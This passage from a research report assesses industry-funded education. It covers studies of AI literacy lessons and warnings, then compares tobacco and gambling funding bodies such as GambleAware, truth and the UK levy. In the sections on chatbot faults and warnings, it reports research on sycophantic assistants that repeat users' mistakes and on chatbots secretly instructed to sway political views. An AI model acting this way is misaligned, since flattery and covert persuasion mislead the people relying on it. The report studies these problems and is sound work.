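The trial could have missed modest benefits. It had only seven schools in each group, and at least two of the comparison schools taught other internet safety lessons in the meantime, which would reduce the measured difference between the groups. Many of the children did not yet post anything online, so they had few privacy habits to improve. The schools were also unusual, since only 19 of about 5,000 invited schools responded.

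When Google announced a revised curriculum, it listed "being civil online" among the areas where pupils' comprehension had improved, but the trial found no significant gain in civility. The closest positive result was in pupils' confidence in dealing with mean behaviour, which Google listed separately. Google behaved better than the tobacco companies had with Life Skills Training, because it paid for a trial with a proper comparison group and the disappointing results became public. But Google also wrote the summary that parents and teachers were most likely to read.

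An evaluation of i-SAFE, an older curriculum that Google did not write, similarly found that children retained what they had learned but did not significantly change their online behaviour (cited in Crimes Against Children Research Center, 2022). *Evaluation of Internet Child Safety Materials Used by ICAC Task Forces* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2012) points to a possible reason. It found that the lessons American police officers and schools were using lacked research-based messages, skill-based aims and chances for pupils to practise.

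### Videos against manipulation

Google's other tested programme was a set of five animated videos, each about 90 seconds long, that its Jigsaw unit made with academics. Each video exposes a trick common in online misinformation, such as scapegoating or the false dichotomy, which presents two options as the only ones. Psychologists call the method inoculation. The videos first warn viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, then show and explain a weak, harmless example of the trick, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ.

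Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested the videos in six online experiments with 6,464 Americans. They randomly assigned each participant to watch either one of the videos or a clip about freezer burn, then asked them to rate ten invented social media posts, some manipulative and some neutral.

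People who had watched an inoculation video were better at telling the two kinds of post apart, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary; researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) The videos had less effect on what people said they would share. In the first five experiments, that effect ranged from 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations, and it was not statistically significant for two of the videos.

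The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some viewers answered a single question about which trick a headline contained. The 11,432 viewers in the comparison recognised the trick about 5% more often than 11,200 similar users who had not seen the advertisement. The effect was 0.09 on the statistical scale they used, just below the 0.10 they had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect. But each view cost about five cents, so a campaign could reach millions of people cheaply.

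Even the small effect on YouTube may be an overestimate. Viewers could skip the ad, so the video group consisted of people who had kept watching, while the comparison group included people who would have skipped. The YouTube test also used only manipulative headlines, so the researchers could not check whether viewers had started to see manipulation in honest ones, as they could in the online experiments.

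One of the five authors worked for Jigsaw, which helped to design the videos, but the choice of subject matters more than the affiliation. The article cites research in which YouTube's recommendation system tended to steer people towards extremist "gurus" who rely on such tricks. The five videos teach viewers to recognise the tricks, but none of them covers the recommendations that can lead viewers to the gurus. The academics might well have chosen the same subjects without Google, since they study persuasion.

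### Lessons about chatbots

Learner counts, such as those Lee and colleagues give for Google's AI courses, can't show whether pupils use chatbots more sensibly afterwards. Researchers need to test whether pupils reject a chatbot's wrong answers and still accept its right ones, because a lesson that only makes pupils doubt everything will lead them to reject right answers too.

A short lesson seems to have had that effect in a small Estonian experiment. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 pupils in their last year of school to read either an explanation of how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it, or a brief general introduction. Each pupil then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested answers, half of which were wrong.

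Pupils who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of ChatGPT's wrong suggestions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right suggestions, compared with 19.1%, and that difference was statistically significant. Together, these figures mean that they made the right decision about ChatGPT's advice on about 4.6 of the eight puzzles, compared with 5.0 for the other group. Yet they were more likely to report that the text had taught them how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

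Puppart and Aru's study of 36 pupils is too small to support firm conclusions. They also excluded five people who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds, which probably left the more diligent readers in that group. Pupils saw screenshots of ChatGPT's suggestions and could not ask it follow-up questions. Puppart and Aru acknowledge that earlier experiments with simulated AI advice found that short texts did reduce reliance on wrong answers.

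A longer lesson with practice had better results in France. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how chatbots fail, judged a chatbot's answers and improved weak prompts (the instructions users type). Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem but, without telling the pupils, left important information out of half the prompts.

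| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference for complete prompts was well within what chance would produce, so these pupils became more selective without becoming suspicious of everything. When pupils without the workshop replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers tended to get worse, which did not happen to workshop pupils who did the same.

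The French study was not randomised, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. Twenty-seven pupils attended but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues, who work mainly at a French public research institute, note that the pupils had a chatbot throughout, so the scores don't show that they learned more science. The workshop also did not cover when to avoid AI altogether, the part of AI literacy that a developer has most reason to leave out.

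Adults can also become more selective about when they use AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, researchers randomly assigned about 600 people to see a short animation, a set of images or neither, then asked how likely they were to put health questions to ChatGPT. For riskier questions, the average intention was 2.42 out of 5 in the animation group, 2.69 in the image group and 3.12 in the comparison group. The groups did not differ on lower-risk questions, so people didn't simply turn against ChatGPT. The study measured intentions, which are weaker evidence than behaviour.

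These results suggest that good lessons may not always lose developers customers. Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are keener to use it, but the French pupils asked the chatbot more questions after their workshop. The health materials reduced trust in ChatGPT but discouraged its use only for riskier questions. Either result might suit a developer that sells a study tool, but the second might not suit one that hopes people will bring their medical worries to a chatbot.

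#### Feeling informed is a poor measure

In the French study, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking habits did not predict how well they handled the chatbot. This matters because many studies of AI literacy depend on such answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 American adults who played the part of a language model in training rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 others. The difference is statistically significant, but the ratings measure what people think they know. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026) also relies on pupils' own reports, from 205 before a workshop and 163 afterwards.

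High confidence can be a sign that people overestimate their skills. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. Knowledge tests are a better measure than self-ratings, but they don't show what people do. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), both interactive simulations and static lessons raised scores on questions about AI, and the better format depended on the topic.

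#### Faults that users can't fix

Chatbots tend to go along with what people tell them, even when it is wrong, a fault researchers call sycophancy. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by their importance for survival, consulted an AI assistant and then gave a final ranking. The more of a person's mistakes the assistant repeated, the worse its advice was. Teaching people about AI beforehand made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final rankings.

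Developers can reduce sycophancy by changing the model, while lessons can only teach users to watch for it. A developer that offers only lessons leaves users to deal with a fault in its product, a pattern that Chater and Loewenstein describe in other industries.

### Warnings next to the chatbot

People can be slow to question AI advice even when they are paid to be accurate. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. People got 27% of the questions right without AI and 9% with the model. Paying the model's users for accuracy raised their score to only 16%, so a small-print warning might have no effect.

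A warning at the right moment can do more. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. The first experiment covered housing policy, and the second covered 15 political questions. The researchers randomly chose some participants to read a four-sentence warning before the conversation. It said that chatbots can be confident but wrong, that others can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

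The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by 48.1%, with a range of 36.8% to 59.5%. But when the researchers combined the results in points rather than percentages, the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The second experiment also tested a warning that disclosed which way the chatbot would argue, and it worked no better than the general one. People's overall trust in AI did not fall significantly.

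The Laude Institute, which is not an AI developer, funded the research. Participants answered right after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether they would remember the warning a week later or stop noticing it if they saw it every day. Orchinik and Rand also note that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political opinions.

Part of the warning told people that chatbots "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". A company would find it much easier to print that chatbots make mistakes. Orchinik and Rand did not test which sentence made the warning effective, but they based it on research showing that people resist persuasion when they recognise the other side's intent. If that is why the warning worked, its most useful part is the one a developer would be least comfortable with. But trust in AI stayed about the same, so a developer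 would have little commercial reason to refuse.

Plain disclaimers have a weaker record. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports an experiment with about 600 people in which a disclaimer did not significantly change trust in AI-generated information, whereas an inoculation message lowered it. But lower trust isn't always an improvement. TRR 318, a German research centre, summarises experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to be distrustful did not improve their results and tended to make them worse. Like the Estonian pupils, they needed to know when to doubt the advice, and they couldn't learn that from a general call for scepticism.

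#### Seeing the mistakes

People can learn when to doubt an AI if they find out when it was wrong. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answer after each question and soon adjusted their reliance on the AI to match its accuracy. People seldom get such prompt correction in real life. They usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and they may not find out for years that financial or career advice was bad.

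Some teachers try to correct children's excessive trust in AI tools. Fortune (2026) describes a training session in which Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs the organisation AI for Education, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The tool labelled Mali "Mail" and Egypt "Sopth", and the audience of teachers and principals gasped and laughed. She recommended the demonstration for any children who trust these tools too much.

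Anyone can see that the map is wrong, which makes it memorable but may lead a class to conclude that AI mistakes are easy to spot. Puppart and Aru chose wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first, and pupils accepted about half of them, so a better lesson would include some errors that the class does not notice until the teacher points them out. An independent educator can take those errors from any chatbot, but a developer's own course would have to use errors from the developer's product or single out a rival's.

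### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers measured effects within minutes or days. The exception is the trial of Be Internet Awesome, which measured them after 6 to 12 weeks and found improvements mostly in knowledge and confidence. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites older research in which inoculation's protection against misinformation weakened after about 13 days without a reminder. It proposes a randomised trial that would compare hands-on AI lessons with explanation-only lessons and no lessons, then, after a delay, check what people do with AI.

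Several school trials may help to fill this gap:

- *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, in Chinese junior high schools, includes a follow-up after three months. The researchers will ask pupils, among other things, whether people still need to learn.
- *Using Generative AI Well* (2026), a University of Zurich trial of training in responsible and effective AI use, runs until the end of 2028. It measures pupils' apprenticeship applications and mock interviews, so it will show more about whether AI helps them find work than about whether they catch its mistakes.
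- *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (2026), from Khon Kaen University in Thailand, is closest to the question of reliance. It ended on 26 August 2026, but the researchers registered it four days later. Registration therefore can't show, as it did for the gambling slogan experiments, that they fixed their plans before they had data.

### Severe risks, and who warns of them

A lesson about AI-designed weapons or loss of control can affect what people worry about and which policies they support. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Trippenbach and colleagues show that messages about AI's dangers can raise worry.

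Making people more worried about AI does not necessarily increase their support for a particular law. Someone frightened of AI-enabled attacks can want stricter licensing, a ban on some models, or more money for their own country's developers to stay ahead. Public First Action and Leading the Future would both welcome a worried public if it reached the conclusions they prefer. A test of a developer-funded campaign on severe risk would therefore need to measure support for several competing policies, including ones the developer opposes.

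Seeing a company's name on a campaign could make people more or less likely to believe its message. The research on intent that Orchinik and Rand drew on suggests that people will resist a message once they see a company's motive behind it. The Australian gamblers who called bookmakers' messages hypocritical reacted this way. But some people may believe a company that warns about its own product because it appears to be speaking against its interest.

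Research on AI lessons and warnings shows that some AI education can work for a short time, but not whether it works less well when a developer pays. None of the researchers gave the same lesson to two groups under different sponsors' names. Finding out would take two experiments. In the first, a developer and an independent body would each write a lesson on the same subject, and researchers would compare what pupils did with a chatbot afterwards, to test whether the funder's interest weakens the content. In the second, researchers would keep the content identical and change only the sponsor's name, to test whether people distrust the source. The second would be easy to run with Orchinik and Rand's warning, which is only four sentences long. Researchers could show it to one group with OpenAI's logo and to another with a university's.

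## Industry money under someone else's control

Nobody has run those experiments. But for more than 40 years companies have paid for research and education that other people control, sometimes by choice and sometimes because a law, a settlement or a judge required it. These arrangements show who could appoint the people in charge, who could end the funding and, in a few cases, what the funding achieved.

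### GambleAware

For about two decades, British gambling companies paid for education, research and treatment mainly through the charity that became GambleAware. It began in 2002 as the Gambling Industry Charitable Trust, after a government review called for a body to fund research and treatment. It relied on voluntary donations from companies. GambleAware described this in a history it produced with the consultancy New Philanthropy Capital as it prepared to close.

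Around 2009 the charity split into one organisation that raised the money and another, the Responsible Gambling Fund, that spent it, so the people asking companies for donations no longer chose the projects. By 2011 the government and others involved had decided that the split wasn't working, and the two halves merged the next year, though separating the roles looks like a sensible way to protect independence. The history doesn't include their reasons.

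From November 2012, half of the merged charity's trustees had links to the industry. In 2016 it took the name GambleAware and appointed an independent chair, and by 2018 nobody from the industry sat on the board. The charity also adopted rules on which donations to accept and how staff could deal with donors, and published its sources of income every quarter.

Funding also became steadier, though it remained voluntary. In 2020 the five largest gambling operators pledged £100 million over four years. In the last year before a compulsory levy replaced donations, companies gave just over £24 million, the lowest since 2021, according to Public Gaming's *GamCare says goodbye to GambleAware*.

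The best evidence that donors did not control GambleAware is that, while still taking gambling companies' money, it asked for policies those companies had little reason to want. In submissions to the government and members of Parliament, it called for a compulsory levy, stronger consumer protection and tighter rules on gambling advertising and sponsorship. The levy also put the charity's own future at risk.

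GambleAware's campaigns changed more slowly than its board. "Bet Regret", a campaign about impulsive betting, began in 2019, after the industry's trustees had left. GambleAware later concluded that raising awareness did little for people too ashamed to seek help, and that campaigns should present harm as the result of heavy marketing and habits that society treats as normal. Its next big campaign, "Let's Open Up About Gambling", took this approach in 2023. An independent board made the new message possible, but GambleAware also needed evaluations and advice from people harmed by gambling to develop it.

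GambleAware reported that more than 90% of the people whose behaviour the 2023 campaign aimed to change had done something as a result, and that contacts with the national helpline rose by 9%. The first figure is self-reported, like the survey results behind the Senet Group's claims for its slogan. The rise in helpline contacts is a better measure, but there was no comparison group.

Critics still doubted the charity's independence. In March 2024 Annie Ashton, whose husband took his own life because of gambling harm, and Will Prochaska, a gambling reform campaigner, complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. According to Good Law Project's *Charity Commission opens investigation into GambleAware* (2024), they argued that long reliance on industry money had led the charity to adopt the industry's framing. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling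 Levy money* (2026), an opinion article on a Labour-supporting website, makes a similar charge against the whole voluntary system, arguing that bookmakers spread the idea of "responsible gambling" through organisations willing to take their money, which kept attention on the gambler instead of on addictive products.

The Commission closed its case that July. Civil Society's *Charity regulator assured of GambleAware’s independence and closes case* (2024) reports that the Commission was satisfied the charity was taking appropriate steps to ensure its independence. GambleAware, in its history, makes the stronger claim that the Commission found no evidence of industry influence. A regulator can check whether trustees follow sound procedures, but would find it much harder to test whether a charity has come to see a problem the way its donors do. Good Law Project said in *Breaking out of the gambling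 industry’s lethal frame* that it remained concerned.

The doubts had practical effects. In February 2022 NHS England told GambleAware, without prior discussion, that it was ending their joint funding of specialist gambling clinics. GambleAware cites this as an example of perceived industry influence limiting its work. When the levy arrived, the government gave the spending decisions to public bodies instead of GambleAware, which had lobbied for the change. GambleAware stopped taking industry money in 2025 and closed in March 2026. People still disputed whose interests it served, even though it had gone eight years without an industry trustee.

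### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, announced the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and pledged it about $80 million a year for 12 years to fund research on ending smoking. Derek Yach, who had helped develop the WHO tobacco treaty as a WHO official, became its president. The foundation had its own board and rules meant to keep the company out of its research.

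WHO announced within weeks that it would not work with the foundation and that governments should not either. The company was also selling heated tobacco, which it promoted to smokers as an alternative to cigarettes. Research on alternatives could therefore help its business even if the company never interfered with a study.

The 12-year pledge lasted about half its term. Philip Morris International reduced its annual payments and in 2023 ended the arrangement with a final grant of $122.5 million. The foundation said it would take no more tobacco money and changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking. It had started with a much longer commitment than GambleAware ever received, but it depended on its only donor to keep that commitment.

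### The Health Effects Institute

The strongest counter-example is the Health Effects Institute, a Boston nonprofit that funds air pollution research. Since it was founded in 1980, it has drawn its core budget in roughly equal parts from the US Environmental Protection Agency and motor vehicle makers. The agency sets exhaust limits that the companies have to meet, so the two funders often hope for different results. One committee of scientists chooses the studies, another reviews the findings, and neither funder can stop publication.

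The institute faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. The agency had based new limits on fine particles partly on two large studies that linked this pollution to earlier deaths. One was by Harvard researchers, and the other used American Cancer Society data. Industry groups disputed the findings and demanded the raw data. The institute instead arranged for an outside team to reanalyse both studies. In 2000 the team confirmed the link, although half of the institute's core funding came from companies that stood to pay for cleaner engines.

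The Health Effects Institute shows that a body can take company money for decades and still publish unwelcome findings, but it does research rather than public education. Other scientists can reanalyse a dataset, but there is no equally clear way to check whether a leaflet has the right emphasis, as the disputes over alcohol and cancer showed. The institute also had a second funder with opposing interests, whereas GambleAware's donors all sold gambling.

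### Truth after the settlement

The tobacco companies that paid for the truth campaign were required to fund it and had almost no say in how it was run. Their 1998 settlement with 46 states set out how to choose the directors of the American Legacy Foundation, which ran the campaign. In the copy published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), the national associations of attorneys general, governors and state legislatures each choose two of the 11 directors. Those six then choose the other five for their expertise in health or child psychology. The companies appoint no directors, but the attorneys general must hold at least two meetings a year with the foundation's directors and three representatives of each company.

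The settlement also barred the foundation from lobbying or taking sides on candidates and ballot measures. The foundation could spend its education fund only on messages about tobacco's addictiveness, health effects and social costs, and could not use the money for a "personal attack on, or vilification of" any person or company. This clause protected cigarette companies, even though the foundation's campaign aimed to turn teenagers against them.

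#### Lorillard's case

The dispute over that clause went to court in February 2002, two years into the campaign. The foundation asked a Delaware judge to declare that its advertisements complied with the settlement, and Lorillard argued that they did not. In "Shredder", young people stand outside a tobacco company's offices with a wood chipper and offer to destroy embarrassing documents. In the radio advertisement "Dog Walker", a man calls Lorillard and offers to sell it dog urine, because urine and cigarettes both contain urea.

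The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006. It held that vilifying someone means denouncing them in terms that are both unfounded and abusive or slanderous. The advertisements drew attention to unflattering facts, such as a 1981 research report that called the teenager of the time "tomorrow's potential regular customer", and Lorillard did not dispute that the report existed. The foundation had gone further on its website, which let visitors send form letters to tobacco company employees. Many of the letters were malicious. A lower court classed them as personal attacks but ordered no remedy, because the foundation had already removed the feature.

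The foundation lost on one point, its argument that tobacco companies had no right to sue it for breaking the settlement. According to Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal*, the case had hampered the campaign and could have shut the foundation down. Lorillard could not appoint a director or withhold a payment, but one clause about tone had let it threaten the foundation for more than four years.

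#### How long the money lasted

It is easy to come away with the idea that the settlement funded truth for ever. American Cancer Society's *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998* mentions the foundation and "funds in perpetuity" in the same sentence. The perpetual payments go to the states. The foundation had two smaller streams of money, and both had end dates:

- a base payment of $25 million a year for ten years, from 1999 to 2008;
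- payments for public education of $250 million in 1999 and $300 million in each of the next four years, a total of $1.45 billion before adjustments.

After the first education payment, the amounts rose with inflation and fell with cigarette sales, so the campaign's income would shrink if Americans smoked less. The settlement provided for more education money after 2003 only if the companies that signed it kept at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Rivals selling cheaper cigarettes pushed the signers' share below that, and the payments stopped.

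The foundation survived because it could invest what it received. Now called the Truth Initiative, it launched a new campaign, "FinishIt", in 2014 for people aged 15 to 21. Hair, Holtgrave and colleagues (2019) report in *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use* that the campaign cost $162 million, and they credit the settlement's money for it. An earlier study estimated that the campaign had kept about 302,000 young people from smoking. They reduced that to about 143,000 for their main analysis, because roughly half of those who start young later stop, and still found that the campaign saved society about $3.1 billion more than it cost.

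Six of the seven researchers worked for the Truth Initiative, and the savings depend on an estimate of how many young people the campaign influenced. But the foundation was clearly still running national campaigns more than a decade after the companies' large payments ended. A donor that pays year by year can't give a campaign that security.

### Florida closes its own campaign

Florida had a truth campaign before Legacy did. The state health department launched it in 1998 with money from a separate settlement with the tobacco companies, so it was under public control from the start. It had a budget of $78 million, and after a year 96% of young people surveyed could identify it.

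Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, report that the legislature cut the programme's funding almost at once, to $38.7 million in 1999–2000, then to $7.1 million, and to $1 million by 2003. They compared eight telephone surveys, six from the campaign years and two from afterwards, each of about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17.

| Period | All ages, 12–17 | Aged 16 and over |
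|---|---|---|
| During the campaign, 1998–2001 | Smoking fell by 31.3% | Fell by 34.9% |
| First years without it, 2001–2004 | Fell by 14.6% | Fell by 26.1% |
| Later years without it, 2004–2006 | Rose by 6.8% (not significant) | Rose by 21.2% |

These are relative changes in the share of young people who had smoked in the past month. Dietz and colleagues think that the campaign kept working for a few years on those who had seen it, and that smoking rose once a new group of teenagers had grown up without it.

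The rise among older teenagers is weak evidence. It was only just significant on a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the direction the researchers predicted, and would not have been significant on a standard two-sided test. The researchers also had no comparison state, and the steep fall in the first three years after the campaign would be hard to explain if ending the campaign caused smoking to rise.

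Elected politicians, not tobacco companies, had the power to end Florida's campaign. Hair and colleagues complain that states in general still underfund prevention, despite receiving more than $27 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes. Making companies pay for public education doesn't stop legislators from spending the money on something else.

### The Real Cost

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more protected source of funds. Since 2009, federal law has required tobacco companies to pay fees that finance the agency's regulation of tobacco. In February 2014 the FDA used some of this money to launch The Real Cost, a campaign for people aged 12 to 17 on television, radio and the internet, and in magazines and cinemas. The agency decides the campaign's message.

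The campaign's slogan was "Every cigarette costs you something", and its early advertisements were about damage to teeth and skin, losing control through addiction, and the toxic chemicals in smoke. Unlike the truth campaign, it didn't attack the industry, but it did cover addiction, which the tobacco companies' own youth programmes had left out. A public funder can therefore tell teenagers things about a product that a company leaves out, even without criticising the company.

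Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young people who had never smoked. Interviewers first visited them at home just before or around the campaign's launch, when they were aged 11 to 16, and they answered three more surveys over the next two years. In each one they watched the advertisements that had been on air and reported how often they had seen each, from never to very often.

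Teenagers with high exposure had an odds ratio of 0.70 (0.55–0.91) for trying a first cigarette, compared with those who had seen little or nothing. The researchers adjusted for factors such as living with a smoker, school performance, a taste for risk and exposure to other anti-smoking campaigns, including the truth campaign. High exposure was not associated with less use of marijuana, which the advertisements had not mentioned. This makes it less likely that the campaign had simply reached more cautious teenagers.

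From this they estimated that the campaign had kept about 350,000 young people from starting to smoke by March 2016. About 900,000 young Americans try a first cigarette each year, so very roughly 15% of those who would otherwise have started in that time did not. Their range of 332,000 to 365,000 is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty in the odds ratio, whose own range of 0.55 to 0.91 is compatible with a cut in the odds of anywhere from 9% to 45%.

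The evaluation also relied on memory, a weakness it shares with most of the truth studies. A teenager who had seen each of four advertisements only rarely could count as having "high exposure." The FDA ran the study and employed some of its authors. Farrelly, of RTI International, had also led the main truth evaluations, so the two strongest cases for compulsory funding share some researchers and methods.

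### Corrective statements

A court can go further and make companies publish the message under their own names. In 1999 the US Department of Justice sued the tobacco companies for deceiving the public, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ordered them to publish corrective statements on five subjects:

1. the health effects of smoking;
2. the addictiveness of smoking and nicotine;
3. the false promise of "light" and "low-tar" cigarettes;
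4. the design of cigarettes to deliver more nicotine;
5. the health effects of second-hand smoke.

The companies appealed, and the first statements did not appear on television and in newspapers until November 2017, 11 years after the order. By then many of the people the companies had misled were dead or had decided years earlier whether to smoke.

*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues, 2019) estimates, from a national postal survey of 3,484 adults in early 2018, that 40.6% of adults and 50.5% of smokers had seen the advertisements. Exposure was lowest among people with no education beyond high school, at 34.5%, and was 37.4% among those aged 18 to 34. By contrast, the government's "Tips From Former Smokers" campaign had reached almost 80% of smokers in three months.

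The comparison puts the statements at a slight disadvantage, because the survey ran from January to May 2018 and the television advertisements continued until November. Of the only 48 smokers who returned the form in April or May, 78.3% had seen a statement, though the true figure could be anywhere from 64% to 92%. The researchers also asked only about statements ordered by a federal court, so anyone who remembered the warning but not the court would have answered no. Even so, the statements seem to have reached people more slowly than a campaign that professionals had designed to persuade them.

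Laboratory research before the launch had found that such statements could correct false beliefs about smoking. Chido-Amajuoyi and colleagues measured only whether people saw the real statements, so their survey can't show whether the statements changed beliefs or helped anyone quit. A judge can guarantee that the statements are true and that the company pays to run them, but has less control over whether people notice them.

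### Courses for opioid prescribers

American opioid makers have had to pay for education aimed at doctors rather than the public. In 2012 the FDA required companies that sold long-acting opioids, such as OxyContin, to fund training on prescribing them safely. The agency outlined what the courses had to cover, and the companies gave grants to accredited medical education providers, which developed the courses. The FDA extended the requirement to other opioids in 2018.

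The arrangement made the companies pay for the courses but kept them away from the lessons. Doctors did not have to attend, and fewer took the courses than the FDA had planned. In 2020 the inspector general of the US health department found the effectiveness of the FDA's opioid safety programmes uncertain. The data were too poor for the FDA to tell whether the programmes were reducing misuse, and nobody had arranged to collect the evidence that would show whether the lessons worked.

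### Britain's gambling levy

Since 6 April 2025, Britain has required licensed gambling companies to pay a levy, after more than 20 years of relying on voluntary donations. The levy is a percentage of their gross gambling yield, which is the money they keep after paying out winnings. Online operators pay 1.1%, casinos and betting shops 0.5%, and smaller sectors such as bingo halls and family arcades between 0.1% and 0.2%. The National Lottery is exempt. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, about five times what companies had given GambleAware in its last year of donations.

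Ministers set the rates, and the regulator collects the money and pursues anyone who doesn't pay, as the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* explains. Public bodies then divide it:

- 50% goes to treatment, through NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments;
- 30% goes to prevention, through the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), which is part of the health department, and the same two governments;
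- 20% goes to research, mostly through the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation.

The research share alone, about £24 million, is as large as GambleAware's last annual income from companies. A central board monitors the system, and the government has promised to publish an annual report on the finances and results.

The UK gambling levy raised money faster than officials decided how to spend it. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that charities in England could apply for prevention grants in the new year and use them from April 2026, a year after the levy began (Parallel Parliament, 2025). OHID told applicants the result 13 days before the new funding period, according to Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout*. NHS England took over treatment in England on 1 April 2026, according to its *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme*, but in mid-May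 SBC News (2026) reported that NHS England had still not said how it would spend its share.

On 30 March, in GambleAware's last days, its chief executive, Anna Hargrave, complained to a parliamentary committee that the new system had no overall leader and no published national strategy. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware* (2026), she also warned that NHS England's refusal to use a single clinical record system could let people at risk of suicide fall between services. GambleAware had spent £8.3 million over the year keeping the system stable while the new funders made their decisions.

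Hargrave's charity was losing its role. The Gambling Lived Experience Network, which warned about the late grants, speaks for people harmed by gambling and had received support from GambleAware. But the government's own actions support the complaint about timing. It offered three months of emergency funding to organisations that had relied on the voluntary system and won nothing from the levy (DCMS's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund*).

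The grants have since reached more recipients. OHID set aside £12 million of prevention money for local councils (UK government, *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding*). By November, its separate fund for charities in England covered 40 organisations (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). The seven newest included Gambling with Lives, a charity that was founded by families bereaved by gambling-related suicide and has campaigned against the industry. It is too early to know whether any of the money has reduced harm.

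Like truth's education fund, the levy creates an awkward incentive. It raises more when people lose more money gambling, so successful prevention would shrink the prevention budget. The risk seems modest because the public bodies that spend the levy have other income and don't set gambling policy, but the incentive would affect a charity that came to depend on levy grants.

### The arrangements compared

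The two education campaigns with the best-measured results, truth and The Real Cost, both ran on money that companies had to pay, and the companies could not appoint the people who decided the message. Requiring companies to pay is not enough on its own, because the opioid courses were also funded this way and nobody can say what they achieved.

| Arrangement | Who paid | Who decided how to use the money | How secure the money was | Result |
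|---|---|---|---|---|
| GambleAware | Gambling companies, by choice | Trustees, half of them linked to the industry in 2012 and none by 2018 | Companies could give less each year; they pledged £100 million for 2020–24 | Recast gambling as a public health problem; closed in 2026 with its independence still in dispute |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Philip Morris International, by choice | Its own board | A 12-year pledge from one donor, which ended it after about six | WHO refused to work with it; it later gave up tobacco money |
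| Health Effects Institute | The US government and car makers, about half each | Independent scientists | Two funders with opposing interests, since 1980 | Confirmed a link between pollution and deaths that industry had disputed |
| Truth | Tobacco companies, under a settlement | A board that state officials and health experts controlled | Large payments ended in 2003; the foundation lived on what it had invested | Linked with less teenage smoking; won a four-year legal fight |
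| Florida's truth campaign | Tobacco companies, under a settlement | The state health department | Legislators cut it from $78 million to $1 million | Teenage smoking fell while it ran; evidence of a later rise is weak |
| The Real Cost | Tobacco companies, through fees | The FDA | Fees fixed by federal law | Odds ratio of 0.70 for trying a first cigarette |
| Corrective statements | Tobacco companies, under a court order | A federal judge | Companies had to pay, but appeals delayed the statements for 11 years | 40.6% of adults had seen one by early 2018 |
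| Opioid prescriber courses | Opioid makers, under an FDA requirement | Accredited course providers, from an FDA outline | Companies had to keep paying while they sold the drugs | Effect unknown, because the data were poor |
| British gambling levy | Gambling companies, by law | Health bodies, a research funder and governments | Just under £120 million in the first year; ministers can change the rates | Late and disjointed start; no results yet |

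## Which safeguards would suit AI developers' money

A school or charity offered money by an AI developer usually cannot get funding from a levy or settlement instead, so it has to judge the offer by its terms. Researchers who study tobacco and gambling have published criteria for assessing such offers, and the histories of GambleAware, the truth campaign and similar bodies show which terms tend to fail.

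### Criteria from tobacco and gambling

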